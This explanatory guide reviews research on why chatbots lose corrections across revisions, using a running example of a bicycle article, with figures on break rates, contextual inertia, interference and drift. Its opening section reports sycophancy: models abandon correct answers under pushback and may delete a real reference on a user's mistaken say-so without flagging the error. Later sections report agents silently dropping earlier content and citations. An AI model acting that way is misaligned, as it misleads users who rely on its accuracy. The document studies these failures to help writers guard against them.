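Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. It matters here because a writer's correction may itself be wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" led ten models to change 46 percent of their answers on average.

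Newer models differ greatly, and how readily a model changes its answer depends on the kind of pushback. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models on moral judgments and measured how much more often each changed its verdict with pushback than without it. GPT-5 mini's rate rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose more under mild questioning (21.7 points) than under the opposite opinion (13.1 points), and Claude Opus 5's did not rise in either case. A chatbot that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still accept a mistaken correction.

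A mistaken correction is more persuasive when it comes with reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability questions and found that a wrong number suggested by the user lowered performance by 11 percent, while a misleading justification lowered it by 34 percent. Larger models are generally harder to sway. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that within one family of models, greater size reduced giving way to the user by up to 81.4 percent, and training for reasoning reduced it by up to 21.6 percent.

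Asking the chatbot not to simply agree is a weak safeguard. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction raised the share of correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen by at most 7.2 percentage points. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason and saw no measurable effect.

Suppose the writer of the bicycle article misreads the list and tells the chatbot that reference 4, a real report, does not exist. The chatbot may well apologize and delete it. The writer should check the reference's number and title before sending the message, because the chatbot may not point out the mistake.

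### "Check reference 7" or "delete reference 7"

Models do badly when asked to "check this reference." *GhostCite* tested 13 models, with web search enabled, on 50 valid and 50 invalid references, presented one at a time. The models were right 38 percent of the time on average, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5 accepted only 8 of the valid references and rejected 28 of the invalid ones. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56 percent by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 valid references. The references came from published papers, so authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid ones, which may have been unusually hard to spot.

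An older test gave better results with a more laborious method. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether a title it had produced existed, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. Real titles scored higher than invented ones in about 89 percent of pairs. Asking GPT-4 in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then comparing the names, worked about as well. But both methods failed on plausible titles. GPT-4 named the same two authors every time for the invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, because they had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues call the methods only partially reliable and too expensive to be practical. Searching for the title outside the chat is quicker and gives better evidence.

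The writer has already done that search, so the model has nothing left to check. A correction usually has to supply a fact, but this one only requires a deletion, so "delete reference 7 and the sentence that depends on it" is a complete instruction. It's safer still to quote the sentence, so that the model doesn't have to infer which one is meant, and to ask it to renumber references 8 to 10 in both the list and the text.

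Asking the chatbot to "replace reference 7 with a real one" is riskier, because without web search or an uploaded source it may invent another title. If the sentence citing the reference is worth keeping, the writer should find a source and give the chatbot its full details, or mark the sentence "source needed" until they find one.

The request to correct the date needs to be just as exact, so that the chatbot leaves the 2019 in reference 4 unchanged: "In the second paragraph, change 'opened in 2019' to 'opened in 2021'."

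## Keeping a correction through later revisions

Suppose the request works and the second paragraph of the bicycle article now gives 2021 as the opening year. The writer still wants other changes, and the chatbot will generate that paragraph again each time it rewrites the full article. The new date will remain only if the chatbot keeps the parts it wasn't asked to change.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. The paper appeared in January, and the team last updated it in November. Its MR DRE tests cover five deep research agents, which write long reports with citations: OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar, LangChain's Open Deep Research, Alibaba's Tongyi and DR Tulu.

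### How MR DRE measures a revision

The tests use 266 research questions. For each one, experts had listed what a good report should contain, typically 13 to 26 requirements. A revision then goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a report.
2. A language model acting as judge gives each requirement a score of 0 (absent), 0.5 (partly met) or 1 (fully met).
3. Another model plays the user. It takes a requirement the report does not fully meet and asks for it in everyday language.
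4. The agent receives the question, every earlier draft and every earlier message, and writes the report again.
5. The judge scores the new report against the same list.

Chen and colleagues call the request in step 3 "content feedback". They also tried "format feedback", which covers only layout or style, and a request simply to reflect on the report and revise it.

Two rates describe the result. For content feedback, the incorporation rate is

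requests fully satisfied after the revision ÷ requests made.

For format feedback, the judge simply decides whether the agent followed the request. The break rate is

requirements whose score fell ÷ requirements with a score above 0 before the revision.

A requirement that drops from fully to partly met therefore counts as broken, even though some of the content is still there.

### What one revision breaks

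| Agent | Content requests satisfied | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, request to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents did what the user asked more than 90 percent of the time, but they also damaged a lot of other content. Break rates averaged 31 percent after feedback on content and 21 percent after feedback on format.

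If a report meets 16 requirements and a user asks for one more, the agent will very probably add it. But at a break rate of 31 percent, about five of the original 16 will come out worse (0.31 × 16 = 4.96). If each of the five drops from fully to partly met, the report loses 2.5 points and gains at most one. A rewrite can also happen to satisfy requirements the user never mentioned, which makes up for some of the loss. Even so, four of the five agents had lower overall content scores on all three sets of questions, by up to 11.5 percentage points, while DR Tulu's scores stayed roughly level.

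Format feedback lowered the content score of every agent, even though it should not affect content. In one case, the simulated user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The new version had shorter, punchier sentences but was missing a paragraph. The ban on em dashes in the bicycle article is the same kind of request, so the writer should check the facts again after that revision too.

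The judge's mistakes explain little of this. Two of the paper's authors reread 30 requirements that the judge had marked as first met and later broken, and they agreed with 95.8 percent of its scores.

### Earlier corrections over several revisions

Chen and colleagues then extended the test to three revisions on 75 of the questions, with one new content request each time. The agents still satisfied about 90 percent of the newest requests. Break rates fell over time for three of the five agents, from 33 to 21 percent on average, but at the third revision all five still broke roughly 20 to 30 percent of what they had previously covered. By then their reports scored 9 to 26 points lower than they would have if the agents had satisfied every request and broken nothing.

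The user had specifically asked for some of the lost content. Sonar's report satisfied 90 percent of all requests made so far at turn 2 but only 66 percent at turn 4, although every request was still in Sonar's context.

By turn 4, the user had made three requests. If Sonar satisfied the newest about 90 percent of the time, it must have satisfied the two older ones about 54 percent of the time on average, because (90 + 54 + 54) ÷ 3 = 66. Losing about 30 percent of earlier fixes at each revision would produce that 54 percent, and Sonar's break rate for its reports in general was similar. This rough calculation suggests that a revision was no less likely to break a passage the user had asked for than any other passage.

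When the simulated user asked for several missing items in one message instead of just one, the agents still satisfied most of the requests, and break rates went down. The writer of the bicycle article would therefore do better to send the three corrections together, which also means one rewrite instead of three. However, Chen and colleagues did not test a mixture of factual corrections and style rules.

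### Damage to citations

To check citations, the team split the reports into individual claims and had a model compare each claim with the web pages cited for it. OpenAI's first reports contained an average of 20.6 supported claims and 15.2 citations, which fell to 11.4 and 8.6 after a single content request. When asked only to reflect, Sonar left all citations out of 68 percent of its revised reports. DR Tulu's citations changed least. The team left Tongyi out of this part because its developers had not trained it to cite sources.

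One report on the DeepSeek models listed 34 sources and cited them by number in the text. The simulated user asked for more about one model's creative abilities and how it handles specialized fields. The revised report listed 20 sources and no longer cited them in the text, so a reader could not tell which source supported which claim.

Research agents can search again during a revision and replace their sources. A chatbot without web search has no new results to add, so it may do less damage of this kind, but it can still drop a reference number or attach it to the wrong sentence. A reference that the writer checked in the first draft needs checking again after a full rewrite, at least to confirm that it still follows the same claim.

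### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's message into a plan of specific, local edits, and the researchers gave the agent a fixed instruction to make only those edits and not rewrite the rest. In the second, they had a different language model do the revision. This model, Qwen3-30B, follows instructions well and could search the web.

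The table shows break rates. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point change since the first report in the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

| Agent and feedback | No remedy | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6% (−22.2) | 16.1% (−26.3) | 10.7% (−30.4) |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1% (−19.9) | 14.5% (−31.7) | 16.8% (−16.3) |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% (−4.1) | 14.1% (+1.3) | 9.5% (−8.4) |
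| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% (−1.8) | 12.1% (−0.6) | 12.6% (−1.4) |

The edit plan cut breakage by nearly half after content feedback, and the reviser cut it by more than 60 percent. Neither helped much after format feedback. Citations in OpenAI's reports still deteriorated badly, and the remedy made the problem worse in three of the four comparisons.

The bicycle writer's request about the date quotes the old and new wording, so it is already a small edit plan. It only needs an instruction to leave everything else as it is. Adding that instruction lowers the risk but does not remove it. With both remedies, a model still wrote out the whole report, so the experiment does not show how much a targeted edit would have helped.

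### How far the break rates apply

The 31 percent is not the chance that a date corrected from 2019 to 2021 will change back. The requirements mostly concern whether a report covers a point, so a single wrong digit may break none of them, while a missing paragraph can break several at once. The content requests also tended to ask for new material, which gives an agent more reason to reorganize a report than a corrected date does.

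The agents ran on models that are now old, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Chen and colleagues tried OpenAI's larger o3 on only ten questions, because each report cost an estimated $5 to $8. Its break rate was 19.1 percent after content feedback and 8.4 percent after format feedback. This may mean stronger models break less, but ten questions are too few to tell. Chen and colleagues also do not establish why the agents' break rates are so high.

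### Whether better feedback helps

The simulated users in MR DRE asked for specific missing items, sometimes several in one message. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested broader guidance, such as which subjects to investigate further and what kinds of sources to consult. The study ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in LangChain's agent on 50 tasks with 1,998 requirements in total.

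The first guided revision helped a great deal. Scores rose by 8 to 15 points, whereas a request to reflect without guidance changed them by less than 3. DeepSeek, for example, gained 199 requirements and lost 198 when it had no guidance. The second guided revision was another matter:

| Model | Requirements met before it | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 1,135 | 237 | 211 | +26 |
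| GPT-4.1 | about 1,192 | 219 | 281 | −62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 1,373 | 197 | 123 | +74 |

Lee's limit for when a challenge helps, *c*/(*c* + *k*), also applies to revisions if *c* is the share of unmet requirements that a revision gains and *k* is the share of met ones that it loses. GPT-4.1 gained 27.2 percent of unmet requirements and lost 23.6 percent of met ones, so its limit was about 54 percent. Its reports already met about 60 percent of requirements, so another rewrite made them worse. DeepSeek's limit was about 78 percent and its reports met about 69 percent, so another rewrite could still improve them.

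DeepSeek lost less, probably because it kept more of its previous report. In the second guided revision it reused 54 percent of the web addresses it had cited and 27 percent of the five-word sequences. GPT-4.1 reused 27 percent of the addresses and less than 2 percent of the sequences, so it had in effect written a new report. Three models are too few to prove this explanation, but it makes sense, because a model that starts afresh has to get every fact right again.

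GPT-4.1 revised a report on the finances of the exchange operator CME Group after feedback that recommended quarterly filings. The agent found some of the missing figures, but it also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from the list.

Full rewrites are therefore most useful while a draft still has large gaps. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the second guided revision had averaged 45 points before it, while those that got worse had averaged 66. Once the bicycle article is mostly right, another full rewrite risks more than it is likely to gain.

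### Changing a detail or changing the task

A model might also lose a correction because it fails to distinguish the current value from the old one. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested this with tasks that have a checkable answer. They started with a complete task and constructed a conversation leading up to it. For example, a user who wants a restaurant in Brooklyn first asks for one in New York and then changes the location. By the last message, the user's request matches the original task, so the original answer key still applies.

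These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved:

| Conversation | Math | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches to a related task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two details added, two revised, two switches | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revising details lowered scores only slightly, and because the four tests had between 50 and 200 tasks each, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Switching tasks, for instance from finding a restaurant to booking it, lowered scores much more in math and database queries. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 96 percent of the time after two revised details and 82 percent after two switches.

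GPT-5.5 therefore usually treated a new value as replacing the old one. But these tasks did not require it to preserve a long earlier text, as revising an article does. A model can correctly state that the scheme opened in 2021 and still damage other parts of the article when it rewrites them.

When a writer uses the same conversation for something new, such as a newsletter summary of the bicycle article, the results on switching suggest it is safer to repeat the corrected facts in that request. In the database test, GPT-5.5's score after two switches rose from 65 to 75 percent when each message restated everything the user currently wanted. That was still below the 80 percent it reached with the whole task in one message.

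### Remains of the old version

Correcting a fact can leave other sentences out of date. If the bicycle article also says that the scheme "celebrated its fifth birthday in 2024", that sentence has to change along with the opening year, even though it does not contain "2019". *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a change to a scientific manuscript reaches the sentences that depend on it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the hard cases, many of which only imply the changed fact, with 0.705 out of 1. The writer should look for such sentences before sending the correction and list them in the request.

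A revision can also make a requested change in full and still refer to the earlier version. Suppose the writer asks for an article about bicycle hire for tourists, then decides to write about commuters. The new draft may open with "Rather than focusing on tourists, the scheme…", which makes no sense to a reader who never saw the first draft.

*AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) measured how often traces of a dropped idea remain in a revised text. In each conversation, the user asked once or twice for a text built around one idea, then told the model to drop it and use another. The study tested eleven models in English and Chinese, in eight fields from technical documentation to hiring. Human annotators judged the texts without knowing which model had written them. Of 2,388 texts that fully adopted the new idea, 472 (19.8 percent) still showed traces of the old one. In 423 of these the model contrasted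 the new idea with the old, and in 33 it described the edit itself. The rate ranged from 5 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 33 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with GPT-5 at 12 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 24 percent.

Earlier drafts may not be the cause. In a third set of conversations, the user never asked for a text based on the old idea, which appeared only as an option in the background material. The rate was almost the same, 19.3 percent. Chu did not test conversations that left the old idea out, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from having it in the context at all.

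Such traces tended to stay. The next version contained one in 272 of 413 cases (66 percent) when the first text after the switch did, but in only 29 of 982 cases (3 percent) when it did not. This is a reason to search a revised draft straight away for "unlike", "rather than", "instead of" and "no longer", and to remove any comparison with a version the reader has never seen.

### Newer models

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for long conversations. One of its four categories, "reliable versioned editing", tests whether a model can revise material over several rounds with a user. This was the hardest category in March 2026, according to *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026). The best model passed 57.5 percent of the tests in this category, and the average was about 38.5 percent.

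The benchmark's makers kept a test only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it. The collection therefore consists of difficult cases, and these figures do not mean that the best model fails at four out of ten ordinary edits. Overall scores have also risen since the March update, when the best was 65.67, for Gemini 3 Pro. A later leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, lists Meta's Muse Spark at 75.52 but does not give separate scores for versioned editing.

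Other kinds of editing have improved even faster. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests how well models change programs that describe three-dimensional objects. The best model passed 9 percent of the tasks in November 2024, 40.1 percent in March 2026 and 67.6 percent six months later. Editing such a program is very different from revising an article, but this much progress is a good reason not to apply the break rates of 2025 models to the chatbots of late 2026. None of these studies measured a break rate for the newest chatbots.

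Writers can check their chatbot's work with a method from programming. Programmers keep the tests for features that already work and rerun them after every change. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) applies this idea to code written by language models, using 542 tasks with eight rounds of requests each. For the bicycle article, a short list is enough: 2021 in the second paragraph, 2019 in reference 4, no trace of the invented reference 7, and the remaining references numbered correctly. The writer adds each new correction to the list and checks every new version against the whole list.

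## Why a corrected error comes back

When the chatbot rewrote the bicycle article to remove the em dashes, the fourth version had 2019 as the opening year again.

Small risks add up over several full rewrites. If each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, the fact survives *n* rewrites with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per rewrite, a single date survives five rewrites about 95 percent of the time, but an article with 40 such facts keeps all of them only about 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

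However, random slips would produce various wrong years, and here the old one came back. Four mechanisms could explain that. The model may copy from its own earlier replies. The old and new years are both in the context, and both may influence the answer. Errors already in the context may make further errors more likely. The model may also fall back on what its training made probable. More than one of these can happen in the same conversation.

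### Models that get lost in a conversation

Much of the research starts from an experiment in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), first released in May 2025. The team split complete tasks from existing benchmarks into "shards", short messages with one piece of information each. In one math problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then mentions the purchase price, then the cost of repairs. Another model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task and simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

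In the paper's rounded figures, scores fell from about 90 percent when the model got the whole task in one message to about 65 percent when the task was split into shards across several messages. The relative loss averaged 39 percent across all models and tasks, but it varied a good deal. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming and from 93 to 46 on database queries. When the team put all the shards into a single message, models kept 95 percent of their original scores, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

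Each model attempted each task ten times, so the team could split the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, roughly its result on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between that score and the 10th percentile, roughly its result on a bad run. Suppose two models both average 60 percent on ten tasks. One solves the same six tasks on every run, so its aptitude averages 60 and its unreliability 0. The other solves nine of the tasks, each on about two runs in three, so its aptitude and unreliability both average 90.

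In the piecemeal conversations, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success on a given run depended much more on chance. The same may apply to the bicycle article, where 2019 could reappear on one run but not the next, even with identical messages.

Laban and colleagues then searched the conversations for behavior that went with low scores and named four causes.

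| Behavior | What the team measured | How it could affect the bicycle article |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | On math and programming, conversations averaged 30.9 points if the model first tried a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 if it waited until the last fifth | The chatbot writes a full draft before it has the city's reports, and 2019 enters the context as a guess |
| Reliance on earlier attempts | Final answers were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the same tasks in one message, apparently because they kept obsolete material | The fourth version takes over wording from the first |
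| Neglect of middle turns | In summaries written after eight messages, 20 percent of citations went to documents from the last message, but only 8 percent each to documents from the second and third | The date correction is no longer the newest message |
| Long replies | On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 percent higher than those with the longest | Every full rewrite adds another 1,600 tokens |

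These comparisons are between conversations that happened to differ, so they do not prove that the behavior caused the failures. For example, a hard problem might cause both the haste and the wrong answer.

The experiment also differs from article writing. Its tasks had definite answers or reference texts to score against, and the later messages mostly added missing information instead of correcting an error. The paper suggests that the loss is greatest when each new message forces changes throughout the answer. In a small extra test on translation, where each message only added two sentences, both models tested did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once. By that reasoning, the ban on em dashes is more likely to damage the article than the corrected date is, because the ban affects every paragraph.

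The reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Giving the model access to documents does not remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss with every retrieval method it tested, partly because splitting up a question also changes what a search finds.

### Copying from earlier replies

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the idea behind this explanation as an inequality:

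P(correct reply | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct reply | user's messages alone).

On average, the model's earlier replies make its next one less likely to be right. They contain its early misreadings, which stay in the context even after the user has supplied enough information to correct them. The 2019 in the first two drafts of the bicycle article is one such error.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this tendency contextual inertia and studied it in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026). One of their tests resembles correcting an article more closely than the shards do. In it, the user's first message states a complete math problem with some wrong values, and later messages correct them one by one.

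To find out where failures came from, the team took problems that a model usually solved when it had all the right information at once, then had GPT-4o sort the failed conversations by cause. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90 percent of the failures to earlier replies that were either wrong or became misleading once new information arrived. In the rest, the model made a new mistake in its last reply.

GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was strong in most cases, and about as strong in conversations that ended badly as in those that ended well. The models therefore repeated themselves whether or not the earlier reply was good. This copying is mostly useful for an article, because it keeps correct sentences in place from one version to the next.

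One model's classification of failures is weak evidence of what caused them, and resemblance alone proves little. For stronger evidence, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited finished conversations of the shard type. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its last answer again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Even Luna, which lost the least when it received tasks piecemeal, lost 13.7 points out of 100.

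On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9 percent). It also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7 percent). The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points. Some of the reversals may be due to chance.

The effect depended on what the replies contained, not on their length. In a subset of 264 conversations, the team repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and the average gain was almost the same (6.8 points against 6.9).

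The inequality does not hold for every model. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies. Results on programming tasks also got worse, presumably because those replies contained useful work.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference. If the same is true of articles, the first draft can still do harm after two newer drafts.

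The problem also occurs in real conversations. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 logged chats, then had another model check whether anything from earlier replies had made them worse. The second model found this "context pollution" in 14.3 percent of 729 replies. GPT-5.2 followed an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction in 39 cases and repeated a false fact in 27. In one chat, the user asked for a program that used one method of analysis and later asked for a different method, but the new program kept a setting that made sense only for the old one.

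Huang and colleagues retested 96 of these cases, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all of them. This again rules out length as the cause. The result is less striking than it sounds, though, because a false fact can hardly carry over from a text that no longer contains it.

Deleting every earlier reply would also remove text that later requests may depend on. In one of the logged chats, the user asked for references and then complained, "The second one is not working." The model needed its earlier reply to identify that reference. To revise an article, it likewise needs at least the latest draft.

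Copying explains why the wrong year is 2019 rather than some other year, but not why the model would take it from the first or second draft when the more recent third draft has 2021.

### Training a model to copy less

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the inertia with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same conversation and training makes the better ones more probable. An answer earned a reward if it was correct, and a smaller bonus based on how probable the model would have found it before this training, given all the right information in a single message. The bonus thus made the model's performance under good conditions the standard for its performance in a long conversation.

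The table shows the percentage of math problems solved when the user had to correct wrong values.

| Model | Before training | Trained with reward for correct answers only | Trained with the bonus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practice on such conversations. The bonus made little difference here but helped more when the user added information instead of making a correction. The models also improved at programming, although they had practiced only on math. In a separate check, they repeated misleading earlier replies less often but still repeated those that had led to right answers.

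All four models are small, and the method works only on problems that a model can solve when it has all the information. Writers also cannot retrain a commercial chatbot. But the results suggest that contextual inertia comes from training, so future models may have less of it.

### Old and new values in the same context

Psychologists call it proactive interference when an old memory gets in the way of a newer one, as when someone gives their previous phone number. Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a classic test of it for language models in *Unable to Forget*. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value in each. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

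Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With few updates, most wrong answers were values that had come just before the right one. With more updates, models also returned much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared in the stream.

Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size and varied how many categories the model had to report, to separate the effect of interference from that of length. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories but less than 5 percent of the time with 46. Larger models were less affected by interference, but a larger context window made no significant difference. Reasoning did not improve results in three of the four pairs of models they compared.

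With 100 updates per category, telling the models to forget the old values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the remaining errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. A message such as "forget that I ever said 2019" is a poor safeguard. A made-up exchange that treated the earlier updates as a finished task worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45.

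Interference helps explain what copying does not, because the model has more than one candidate for the opening year in its context and does not automatically use the newest. But interference alone is unlikely to make a strong model lose a single date. The bicycle article has only one correction and two candidates. In the experiment, medium-sized and large models gave perfect answers at the lowest number of updates, even with 46 categories to track. GPT-5.5 also handled revised details well in the test by Tack and colleagues.

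Errors may be more likely to return in longer passages. With 20 updates per category, every model's accuracy dropped below 40 percent when each value was ten words long instead of one. An article rarely goes through 20 versions, but a reworded sentence gives the model more words to mix up than a corrected year does.

The test also used direct questions about the latest value. In the fourth request, the user does not ask for the opening year, and the model writes it while dealing with punctuation. The experiment does not show whether this difference makes a mix-up more likely.

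### Errors that make further errors likelier

A model's error can lead to further errors in the same reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly said no, then justified its answer with a false calculation, 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate session, ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of such false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent. So the models had written claims they could identify as false, apparently to stay consistent with an answer they had already given.

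In a more recent study, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found the same pattern in longer texts by checking individual claims in replies by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the version with 8 billion weights, 29 percent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. After an unsupported claim, the rate was 1.71 times as high, or about 50 percent. In the smallest model the factor was only 1.08, but that model was wrong most of the time. Errors can also cluster because parts of a subject are hard. Chakrabarti reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by comparing only replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

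In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy at each step declined as the conversation went on.

To find out why, the team planted a chosen share of wrong totals in the model's earlier replies. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The scoring allowed for a wrong starting total, so a model lost points only for a new mistake. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. This is probably because models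 learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to be followed by more of them.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were an exception. Their accuracy stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Reasoning models did poorly in the shard experiment, but that was a different task. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A model revising an article has to refer back to the earlier draft, so it may not have the same protection.

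Self-conditioning predicts more errors anywhere in the text, so by itself it does not explain why 2019 in particular comes back. One wrong date in 1,200 words is also a far lower error rate than the experiment needed to show a strong effect. Self-conditioning better explains why em dashes return, since three drafts full of them set a clear pattern for the fourth.

Making the text consistent could also bring back a wrong date more directly. If a scheme's opening year has been corrected from 2019 to 2021, but a sentence about its fifth anniversary in 2024 remains, the two no longer agree. A model that rewrites the whole text may resolve the conflict by changing 2021 back to 2019.

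### What training made probable

The first draft had no earlier version to copy from, so the year 2019 came from the model's weights unless the writer's request or an uploaded source suggested it. If the weights favor that year, it can return whenever the model rewrites the whole article, unless the correction influences the output more strongly than the weights do.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models learn associations between sequences of words, and that false or outdated training text creates wrong associations. Repeated wrong answers in the context then strengthen these associations. On this account, the old drafts would add to an existing preference. Tran's tests, in which a fresh chat repaired none of the persistent errors, show that a model's weights alone can produce the same mistake again, but not that a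 correction loses its effect over time.

The same wrong date is also unlikely to come back. The model may never have learned when a local bicycle scheme opened, in which case a new guess could just as easily be 2018 or 2020.

The explanation works better for facts that changed after training and for popular misconceptions. Suppose the article names the city's former mayor. The training text may contain that name thousands of times, while the context contains the new mayor's name only once or twice. The explanation works even better for em dashes, because a punctuation habit does not depend on any particular fact and can reappear in every new sentence.

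### Telling the explanations apart

A programmer can test these explanations by altering the history before the model writes the fourth version. None of the experiments above did this with an article, but their methods suggest how to do it.

| Change to the conversation | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace 2019 with 2016 everywhere, including in the date request and reference 4 | If 2016 comes back, the error came from the context; if 2019 appears, it came from training |
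| Move the old drafts out of the chatbot's replies and into a file from the writer | If the old year returns less often, the model gives its own replies special weight; if it returns just as often, competition between values is more likely |
| Give the right year in every draft, but plant wrong prices and names | If new errors appear elsewhere, errors in the context are producing more errors |
| Remove the sentence about the fifth birthday | If the old year stops coming back, the model was making the text consistent |

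In a related test on math problems, *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) adds a reply in which the model appears to have already solved and checked the problem, with a wrong result, and then asks for the final answer. Tsui found that models are more likely to overlook errors in their own text than in a user's, which is another reason to expect that it matters whether the old year appears in the model's message or the user's.

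Because results vary so much from run to run, each version of the test needs at least ten runs.

A writer with an ordinary chat window can still look for clues by comparing the faulty version with earlier drafts. If the whole sentence has returned to its first-draft wording, the model probably copied it from there. If the sentence is new and only the year is old, the cause is more likely to be competition between the two dates or a leftover detail such as the fifth birthday. A year that appears in no earlier draft suggests a random slip or a fresh guess.

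## Keeping a style instruction in force

The fourth version of the bicycle article has no em dashes. The writer asks for one more paragraph, about the scheme's winter opening hours, and the chatbot writes one that contains two em dashes.

Unlike the corrected date, the ban on em dashes also applies to sentences on subjects that have not come up yet, and it runs against a habit that many models learned in training. Small risks add up, as they do over several rewrites. If a model followed the rule in 99 percent of sentences, with each sentence independent of the others, a 60-sentence article would have no em dashes only about 55 percent of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

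A chatbot can break a style rule from the start because its habit is stronger than the rule, and a single reply is enough to show this. It can also follow the rule at first and then less reliably as the conversation goes on, which is called instruction drift. To measure drift, researchers have to test the same rule repeatedly in one conversation.

### Measuring drift

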